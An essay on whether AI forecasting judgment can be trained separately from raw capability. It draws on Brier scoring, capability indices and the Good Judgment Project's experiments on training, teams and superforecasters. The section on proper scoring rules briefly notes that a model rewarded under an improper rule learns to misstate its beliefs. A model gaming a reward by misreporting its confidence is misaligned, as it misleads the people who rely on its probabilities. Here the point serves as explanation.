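# Can good judgment be trained into AI systems separately from raw capability?

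## What good judgment means and what training it separately would require

Good judgment, in ordinary speech, is the ability to form sound opinions and make good decisions when the facts are incomplete. Psychologists can measure part of it by asking people how likely various future events are and comparing their answers with what happens. The Good Judgment Project, an American research group that ran large forecasting experiments from 2011, found that some people are consistently better at this than others, and that a short course improves accuracy. AI systems can do the same exercise, which raises the question of whether developers can train a system to judge uncertain matters better without making it more able at everything else.

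Governments and AI companies face dangerous choices, such as whether to release a very powerful AI system, and an AI adviser with good judgment could help them. But if judgment improves only in step with every other ability, the adviser becomes useful at about the same time it becomes dangerous. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI, therefore sets the aim of high "epistemic capabilities" at any given level of general capability. These include skill at understanding and predicting the world, as opposed to building new technology. The hope is to prevent "unforced errors" by leaders who do not want a catastrophe but underestimate the chance of one.

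### Three abilities under one name

Linch (2020) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* The answers differed widely. The user weeatquince guessed that forecasting makes up about 1% of good judgment and listed nearly forty ingredients, including setting an agenda, knowing whom to trust and seeking evidence against one's own plan. Linch replied that about fifteen of these were closer to forecasting than to anything else. The reply is persuasive, since a forecaster who trusts the wrong people or avoids contrary evidence will get the probabilities wrong. Much of the disagreement was about how to classify these skills. Linch eventually gave a clearer definition, that good judgment means forming good enough models of the world and then making good decisions with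 them, and that forecasting bears directly only on the models.

Estimating probabilities from the evidence available is thus one ability, and "forecasting judgment" is a convenient name for it.

Choosing well is a separate skill from estimating accurately. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use "judgment" to mean one part of this skill, which is finding out what each action would be worth in each possible state of the world. Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose the payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, and approving a fraud costs the bank $500. If refusing an honest customer costs $20, approval has an expected cost of $25 against $19 for refusal, so the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest customer costs $40, it should approve. Unless the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs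 to know these costs as well as the probability of fraud. The three economists assume that only people can work out such payoffs. That was a modelling choice in 2019 and tells us little about current AI, but the distinction between prediction and judgment doesn't depend on it.

Some considerations in a decision are never expressed as numbers. In *Good judgement and its components*, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes someone deciding whether to publish a catchy advert that contains a minor inaccuracy. The rule against lying is a reason not to publish it. A marketer's advice, a spreadsheet and a gut feeling about the result may support other choices, and the person has to decide how much weight each deserves.

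*Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts picking the right questions as part of good judgment and acknowledges that forecasting does not cover it. MichaelStJules, a contributor to the Forum thread, made the same point and added that forecasting as usually understood leaves out fundamental questions about ethics or consciousness, which no future event will settle. This is a serious gap for an AI adviser, which could answer every question accurately and never point out that its users should have asked a different one.

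Research has concentrated on estimating probabilities because forecasts can be checked against what happens. One of the Good Judgment Project's questions was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and on that date anybody could look up the outcome. There is no comparable way to check an estimate of what a bank's goodwill is worth, or a decision that Berlusconi's future was worth asking about. Checkable outcomes also let researchers study many forecasts at once. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. 80,000 Hours expects that people who improve at forecasting will probably improve their general judgment as well. That is plausible, but it is based on an apparent overlap between the skills, not on a measurement of whether improvement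 in one carries over to the other.

### Scoring a forecaster

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that most forecasting research still uses. For a yes-or-no question its modern form is

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

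Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters gaming their scores. Under many scoring schemes, a forecaster could do better by "hedging", that is, by forecasting something other than what he believed. Hedging can't improve his expected Brier score, where lower is better. If he believes the probability is b and states p, his expected score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when he states what he believes. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

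Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, without the squaring, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. A developer who rewards an AI model under an improper rule therefore trains it to misstate its beliefs.

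The average score mixes two skills. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard way to pull them apart, which goes back to work by Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals r(1 − r), where r is the base rate (the share of events that happen). Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and whose other forecasts match in the same way, has a reliability term of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often events happen at each stated probability and the base rate. It grows as the forecaster gets better at giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that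 do not.

Take twenty days with rain on six of them, so that the base rate is 30% and uncertainty is 0.21, and three imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% on ten days (five wet), 10% on the other ten (one wet) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Carla | 90% where Ben says 50%, 10% where Ben says 10% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

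Anna always forecasts the base rate, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Ben is just as well calibrated and also knows something about the weather. Carla sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she is so overconfident that she scores worse than Anna. Overconfidence in just one kind of situation can be enough to cause this. In Siegert's simulation, the forecaster states the exact probability in five situations out of six, but says 100% in the sixth when the true chance is 55%, and scores worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

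A statistician could repair Carla's forecasts without knowing any meteorology, by changing every 90% to 50%. No such correction could make Anna's forecasts as good as Ben's, because hers contain no information. 80,000 Hours quotes a hypothesis along the same lines from Luke Muehlhauser's review of the research, that calibration training mostly helps calibration, while knowledge of the subject mostly helps resolution. If that is right, calibration is easy to improve separately, and resolution is hard.

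Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so scores for yes-or-no questions run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those on the modern 0-to-1 scale. His own example used ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). The Good Judgment Project used the original formula. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

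A good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions, even for someone who knows all the payoffs. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that in any decision problem with bounded payoffs, if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best given the forecast, the resulting payoff is a proper scoring rule. It also states the converse, that every bounded proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. So the Brier score matches one pattern of stakes, and other stakes would weight the errors differently. The mismatch is severe for rare disasters. If the true risk is 2%, a forecast of 0.1% adds less than 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, yet anyone who relies on that forecast will think the disaster is twenty times less likely than it is. A strong average score on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of good advice about catastrophes.

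### Raw capability

Raw capability is how well a system performs across many kinds of task, such as coding, mathematics and research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises it in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts the capability of each system and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale, so that systems can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

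A single number for general capability makes sense only if systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the systems identically. Between tests of different kinds, it was still 0.68. This is a good reason to suspect that forecasting will improve along with other abilities, though the correlations are loose enough that it could vary partly on its own. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second, much smaller component, on the border of statistical significance, which roughly separates systems that are good at acting as agents from those that are good at vision and mathematics.

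Anyone comparing forecasting with raw capability should also check which benchmarks the index includes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) listed forecasting among the subjects covered by benchmarks it had recently begun tracking, and said that seven of its latest additions fed into the index. If the index includes a forecasting test, some of its correlation with forecasting comes from comparing forecasting with itself.

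### What "separately" could mean

The claim that developers could train judgment separately comes in three strengths.

On the weak reading, systems of equal raw capability differ in forecasting judgment. To confirm this, a researcher would ask systems with the same capability score about events that postdate all their training data, and would need to find gaps in Brier score that recur on a fresh set of questions. If the gaps disappear on a large fresh set, the weak reading fails. A high correlation between forecasting and capability would not refute it, because even at a correlation of 0.9, the spread of forecasting scores among equally capable systems would be about 44% of the spread among all systems.

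Some of that spread would be due to chance, though, especially in small samples. With 250 forecasts per run, Siegert's estimates of resolution typically varied by about 0.008 between runs, when the true value was 0.029.

*Safetywashing* (2024) provides some older evidence on the weak reading. It combined a set of capability benchmarks into one "capabilities score" and measured how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Truthfulness correlated strongly with the score, and calibration only weakly. But the systems of 2024 are far behind today's, and calibration is the part of forecasting one would expect to separate from capability first, so the result doesn't settle whether resolution separates too.

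On the middle reading, some intervention raises judgment more than it raises other abilities. We could test this by measuring a system on both before and after the intervention, but the two gains may not be comparable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way the Celsius scale does. If so, nobody can say whether an improvement of 0.01 in Brier score is larger or smaller than a gain of five index points.

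A comparison that uses only the order of scores on the index avoids this problem. Suppose that systems at 150 on the index usually have a Brier score of 0.17, and systems at 155 usually have 0.16. A laboratory trains a system at 150 on forecasting and improves its Brier score to 0.16. If the system is now at 151 on the index, it forecasts as well as systems that rank above it, so the laboratory has improved its forecasting judgment with little or no improvement in raw capability. If it is now at 155, the laboratory has improved the system generally, and the result does not support the middle reading. The laboratory also needs a control, in which it gives a copy of the original system an equal amount of training on another subject, such as mathematics. If the copy's forecasts improve just as much, the gain did not depend on training with forecasting questions.

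On the strong reading, training judgment separately means that an intervention raises judgment and no other ability. Showing that one other ability clearly rose as a result would refute a claim to have done this, but no set of tests could fully confirm the claim, because an untested ability may have risen. The correction to Carla's forecasts would meet this standard because it changes only the numbers she reports. Resolution is harder to improve separately, because whatever helps a system work out which events will happen, such as better recall or better weighing of evidence, could plausibly also help it guess which change will fix a program or which experiment is worth running.

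The safety motive does not require the strong reading, because an adviser that gained a great deal of foresight and a little coding skill would still be useful. The weak reading has a modest use, since a government could pick the system with the best judgment from several that are equally dangerous. But to get good advice before the danger arrives, developers need a way to improve a system's judgment more than its other abilities, so the middle reading must be true.

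## Experiments on training and teaming human forecasters

Psychologists have tried to improve people's forecasting judgment on its own and tested the results in randomised experiments. Most of the evidence comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based groups recruited volunteers and competed to give IARPA the most accurate daily probabilities for events around the world. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

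The victory alone is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the project also used statistical algorithms to combine its volunteers' forecasts. The project's experiments on its volunteers are much better evidence, because it randomly chose which training each volunteer received and who worked in a team.

### The first two years

Mellers and colleagues describe the first two years, in which the volunteers forecast 199 events. The volunteers were not representative of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree, 64% had some postgraduate training, 83% were men, and each took about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, which was rewarded with a place on a leaderboard.

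Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities whenever they liked. A forecaster's score on a question was the average of their daily Brier scores.

In Year 1, about a third of the 1,593 volunteers received no training, a third received "probability training" and a third received "scenario training". Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that discussed the questions on a website. This made nine groups of about 177 people. Year 2 had four groups, each with slightly more than 200 members. People received either probability training or none, and worked either alone or in teams of up to 15.

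Both kinds of training took place once, at the start of the year, and lasted about 45 minutes. Probability training began with comparison classes, sets of similar cases that give a base rate. As an example, the trainers asked whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia the following March. The dynasty had ruled for 80 years, and the trainers put the chance that such a long-lived autocracy survives another year at about 90%. That is a far better starting estimate than the 50% that someone who knows nothing about the country might give.

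The trainers then introduced the news that the king was ill. If he has a 25% chance of dying before March, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives, the overall chance of collapse is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%. The estimated chance that the regime survives therefore falls only from 90% to 87.5%, although someone reading a headline about a dying king might expect a much larger change.

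The rest of the training was similarly general and included hardly any information about world politics. Trainees learned to lower an event's probability as its deadline approached without news, to average the estimates of experts, polls and statistical models, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence. They also took a general-knowledge quiz, stated how sure they were of each answer, and then saw how their confidence compared with their results.

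Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

The scores below use the original scale from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50. They cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

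| Year | Working arrangement | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 | Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
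| 1 | Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Alone | None | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Alone | Probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Team | None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Team | Probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Superforecaster team | Mixed | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Probability training lowered the scores of people working alone by 6% to 10% in every period. That is a large effect for 45 minutes of training in a tournament that lasted eight to ten months each year, but it is small compared with the benefit of waiting for news. In Year 1, the scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 in the first week to 0.31 in the last.

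Teams gained more than trained individuals did, and their lead was usually largest near the end of a question, when there was more news to share. Members who posted more comments tended to be more accurate. The published significance tests overstate the certainty because they count every team member as a separate case, although teammates read the same articles and influence each other's forecasts. But the teams were ahead in both years, in every period and at every level of training, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

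It is unclear how much teamwork itself helped the teams, because the project also taught members to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively. An ordinary committee without this guidance might do worse.

The benefits of training and teamwork partly overlapped. In Year 2, Mellers and colleagues found a statistical interaction between the two, with untrained people who worked alone doing much worse than everybody else. They used scores standardised within each question to allow for the fact that people chose their own questions. The raw scores in the table also show the overlap, because training did little for people who were already in teams. Trained and untrained teams both scored 0.16 in the last week, and trained teams did slightly worse in the first. Perhaps a teammate who objects to a rash forecast has some of the same effect as training.

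A better forecasting method can still score worse on some questions. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. Such events had happened in roughly 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 here, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Only an average over many questions can show that the trained teams had the better method.

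### Superforecasters

After Year 1 the researchers put the 60 best performers, five from each experimental condition, into five elite teams of twelve. In Year 2 these "superforecasters" beat every other group by a wide margin. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those of untrained people working alone in its last week.

This is much weaker evidence about causes than the results for ordinary teams. The researchers chose these people for their accuracy, so they would probably have done well in any arrangement. The project also had no comparable group of top performers who stayed where they were. To measure the effect of elite teams, it would have needed to find, say, 120 top performers and randomly assign only half of them to such teams.

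The superforecasters also worked harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61. Their lead therefore reflects talent, effort, good colleagues and perhaps the motivation of being called superforecasters.

The forecasters with the best scores in Year 1 did not fall back towards the average in Year 2. They would have if their scores had been mostly luck, so differences in forecasting judgment between people are real and persistent. A later paper, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015), concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The discovery is well documented, but the stronger evidence for the creation comes from the randomised experiments on training and ordinary teams.

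### Four years of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment through all four years. The module changed along the way but never took more than an hour. In the first version, the acronym CHAMP summed up the advice of the probability training: comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. From Year 3 the researchers taught a longer list, CHAMPS KNOW:

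- **C**omparison classes
- **H**unt for the right information
- **A**djust and update forecasts when appropriate
- **M**athematical and statistical models
- **P**ost-mortem analysis, or looking back at past forecasts
- **S**elect the right questions to answer (in Year 4, select how much effort each one deserves)
- **K**now the power players and their preferences
- **N**orms and protocols of institutions
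- **O**ther perspectives should inform forecasts
- **W**ildcards, accidents and other surprises

The gains, again on the scale from 0 to 2, were as follows.

| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability (CHAMP) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both, in a single module | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
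| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW, revised | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 6 to 11%, though their own figure for Year 2 is 12%. These figures may overstate the effect of training, because the analysis leaves out everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In Year 1 that left 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, although the groups had started at similar sizes. If the training put off less committed volunteers, the trained people who remained were keener than the untrained people, and some of the gain would reflect that. This cannot explain the whole effect, since Mellers and colleagues did not exclude people who answered few questions and also found that training helped.

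#### Which parts worked?

Everyone in a trained group received the whole module, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the ten principles. They wanted to win the tournament and did not set out to test each principle on its own.

The closest thing to a test came in Year 4, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts explained using comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those explained without citing any principle. Comparison classes were also the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores.

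This kind of link doesn't show that the principle caused the improvement. Forecasts that cited post-mortem analysis had a very poor average score of 1.04, but people mostly do post-mortems after getting something wrong, so the score doesn't show that the practice makes forecasters worse. Similarly, people who think to look for a comparison class may already be better forecasters. Using comparison classes plausibly caused much of the improvement, but the experiment did not test this.

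There is also little evidence that the political part, KNOW, added anything. Forecasters who cited its principles did no better as a result, and the gains from training were smaller in the two years that included it than before. The questions and many of the people had also changed, so the smaller gains don't show that the political material did harm.

The Year 1 comparison between the two kinds of training raises a more basic doubt about whether the content of the training mattered. Scenario training worked as well as probability training in Chang and colleagues' sample. In the fuller sample, probability training did better, but scenario training still beat no training. Two rather different lessons had similar effects, perhaps because they shared some useful advice or because any serious lesson about forecasting made people take more care. A control group that spent the hour on an unrelated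 subject would have helped to settle this, but the untrained volunteers received no lesson.

#### Effort, practice and ability

A contributor to *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the related worry that trained people might do better simply because they put in more time, and that a score averaged over every day of a question rewards frequent updating. Trained forecasters did update more, making 1.58 forecasts per question in Year 1, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and 4.27 compared with 1.90 in Year 3.

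Extra effort was probably one way in which training helped, but not the main one. Chang and colleagues estimated that extra updating accounted for about a fifth of the effect of training in Years 1 and 3, and found no significant effect of this kind in the other two years. Mellers and colleagues found that training still predicted better scores after they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. In Year 1, trained people were already ahead in the first week of a question, before updating could have made much difference.

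Chang and colleagues call the number of forecasts per question "targeted practice". In all four years, targeted practice, training and cognitive ability each predicted accuracy when the other two were held constant. They measured cognitive ability with tests of numeracy, abstract reasoning and the habit of checking an intuitive answer. All the predictors together, including two measures of motivation, explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

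Training is the only one of the three that the researchers assigned at random. Forecasters chose how often to update, and those who updated often may have been more interested or better informed. Volunteers who returned for another year did no better than newcomers, despite months of scores and feedback, so an hour of training apparently helped more than a year of participation.

The results on ability matter most for whether judgment can be improved separately. In Year 1, more able people gained slightly less from the scenario version of the training. After Year 1, there was no significant relationship between ability and how much people gained. So the benefit of training did not depend on ability. Nobody retested the volunteers' general ability afterwards, but 45 minutes on base rates is unlikely to have changed it much. This is good evidence that training can modestly improve people's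 judgment without improving their general ability.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can become more accurate by learning more about the events or by making better use of what she already knows. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built the BIN statistical model to separate these two sources of improvement in the tournament data. The following example illustrates the model's three components. From here on, all scores are on the 0-to-1 scale.

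Suppose a forecaster says 90% on half of her questions and 50% on the other half, but every event really has a 70% chance. The difference between her two numbers is then pure noise. Her 90% forecasts score 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, which averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Her 50% forecasts always score 0.25, so her overall score is also 0.25. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21.

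Now suppose that half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and that she assigns each event its true probability. Her forecasts look the same as before, but their spread now reflects real differences between the events' chances. She averages 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall.

Bias is an error in the same direction every time. If every event has a 70% chance and a forecaster always says 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.22, instead of the 0.21 she would get by saying 70%.

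A single formula covers all of these cases:

Brier score = Var(y) + (average p − average y)² + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, y)

As before, p is the forecast and y the outcome. Var(y) is the uncertainty term from the earlier decomposition, and the squared term is the error due to bias. Var(p), the spread of the forecasts, always adds to the error, by 0.04 in the example. The last term reduces the error by an amount that depends on how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. The reduction is zero when the spread is noise and 0.08, twice Var(p), when the spread matches real differences.

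A forecaster who changes their mind from day to day is noisy in this sense, but so is one who always reacts to the same irrelevant detail, because their forecasts still vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

#### How the model works

Researchers never see the true chance of a real event, so they cannot simply read off the three components. Satopää and colleagues instead imagine that each event has a hidden score, Z\*, which adds up every signal that bears on it, including signals nobody can see yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster has her own reading of the signals, Z, and the model defines the components as follows:

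- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The forecaster turns her reading, Z, into a probability with the formula p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The calculation uses hidden scores because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and near those limits a large bias leaves little room for noise.

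The model assumes that the hidden scores follow a normal distribution, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the events are independent and share one base rate. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them and we could not estimate them from the data.

The researchers recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which gave bias a consistent meaning. About 19% of the questions ended in a change. The main analysis covers yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and uses the forecasts in place 30 days before the answer was known.

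They then estimated the three components for two groups at a time, such as trained and untrained people. To divide the difference in Brier score among the components, they changed them one at a time from the first group's value to the second's and recorded how much the expected score changed at each step. These changes depend on the order of the steps, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

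The table gives the actual Brier scores and the contribution of each component, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
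| Teamwork, trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained people alone | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For people working alone, the estimated probability that training increased their information was 0.52, about what one would expect if it had no effect. Teamwork reduced noise and bias and increased information, with probabilities of at least 0.99 for each. Superforecasters also had an advantage in all three, though the evidence that they were less biased is weaker, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.90 in the two comparisons. Because the researchers had selected the superforecasters, these comparisons show how they differed from other people, not the effect of working in elite teams.

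#### Why debiasing reduced noise

Training designed to correct biases mainly reduced noise, partly because of how the BIN model defines bias. In the model, bias means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random errors push forecasts too far from the base rate in both directions.

Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence using nearly half a million forecasts from the first three years. They compared forecasters' confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened.

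| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3% |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0% |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8% |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7% |

Trained people working alone picked the right outcome only slightly more often than untrained people. Their confidence changed more, and it fell. Teams had a clearer advantage in picking the right outcome, which fits the finding that teamwork, unlike training, added information.

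Combining forecasts can help in the same way. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) applied the BIN model to methods of pooling forecasts. They found that a simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

The exact percentages from the BIN model are less reliable than the general pattern. In several comparisons, the three contributions add up to less than the actual fall in the score, so the model does not account for all of it. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could also include systematic errors that the model leaves out, although the method recovered the right values from simulated data. When they tested simpler versions of the model on new data, letting information differ between groups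 hardly improved the predictions. The evidence for noise reduction is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much information each group had.

The analysis also found that about ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they moved their probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves their Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 if the event doesn't happen. Over many questions, these small gains could decide who wins, so a person who cares only about first place may accept the risk of an occasional very bad score. A prize for the best Brier score may therefore fail to reward honest forecasts, even though the score itself rewards them.

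#### Accuracy without new knowledge

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved resolution as well as calibration. Better resolution seems to require more information, so this result still looks inconsistent with the BIN model's estimates, which show no increase in information among trained people working alone.

Both findings can be true, because noise also lowers resolution. Suppose half of the events have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance, and a forecaster can tell which are which. If she forecasts 70% and 30% accordingly, her resolution is 0.04 and her Brier score is 0.21. Now suppose she adds or subtracts 20 points on each question for reasons unrelated to the event, such as her mood or the last article she read. She then says 90% or 50% for the likelier events and 50% or 10% for the others. Her 50% forecasts mix the two kinds of event, so her resolution falls to 0.02.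 Her Brier score rises to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

A correction like the one for Carla's forecasts, changing 90% to 70% and 10% to 30%, would lower this forecaster's score to 0.23, but it could not tell apart the events she forecast at 50%. If she stopped making the random adjustments, her score would return to 0.21 and her resolution would double, without her learning anything new about the events.

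This makes resolution less of an obstacle to improving judgment separately from capability. Resolution depends partly on knowledge, which consistency can't supply. But if a forecaster already has useful information and applies it erratically, better habits can improve both calibration and resolution. Satopää and colleagues estimate that, for untrained people working alone, noise accounted for about half of the gap between their forecasts and perfect ones, bias for a third, and missing information for about a sixth.

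## Studies of intelligence and thinking style in good forecasters

An hour of training helped volunteers of different ability about equally, which suggests that judgment and intelligence are different. Psychologists have also studied this by comparing people. If the best forecasters were simply the most intelligent, "judgment" would be little more than another name for intelligence, and developers might have to make an AI system more capable in general to improve its judgment.

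### What predicted accuracy

Mellers and colleagues compared 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years of the Good Judgment Project and made at least 30 forecasts. The tests they had taken beforehand included a short form of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They also took true-or-false quizzes on current affairs and filled in questionnaires about how they think.

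In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure forecast more accurately.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge, Year 1 quiz | 0.18 |
| Political knowledge, Year 2 quiz | 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Time spent before forecasting (Year 2 only) | 0.30 |
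| Forecasts per question | 0.49 |

In terms of ranks, these correlations mean that someone who did better than 84% of the volunteers on Raven's matrices would, on average, forecast better than about 59% of them. The figure is 54% for open-mindedness and 69% for frequency of updating. We can learn little from the low correlation for numeracy, because the test had only three questions and almost everybody found them easy.

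Past accuracy predicted future accuracy much better than any of the tests did. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. So forecasters differed in some lasting way that intelligence tests mostly did not capture. Part of this difference may have come from sustained effort, or from being on the same team for two years, rather than from better judgment.

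The correlation of 0.23 understates the role of intelligence, for two reasons. Neither the test nor the accuracy score is a perfect measure. Mellers and colleagues put their reliabilities at 0.71 and 0.88, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two, which gives 0.29. The volunteers were also an unusually able group, and a narrow range of ability hides some of its effect. If the general public's ability varied u times as much as theirs, a correlation of r among the volunteers would become

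R = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.29 and a guess of u = 1.5, R is 0.41. Intelligence would still account for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

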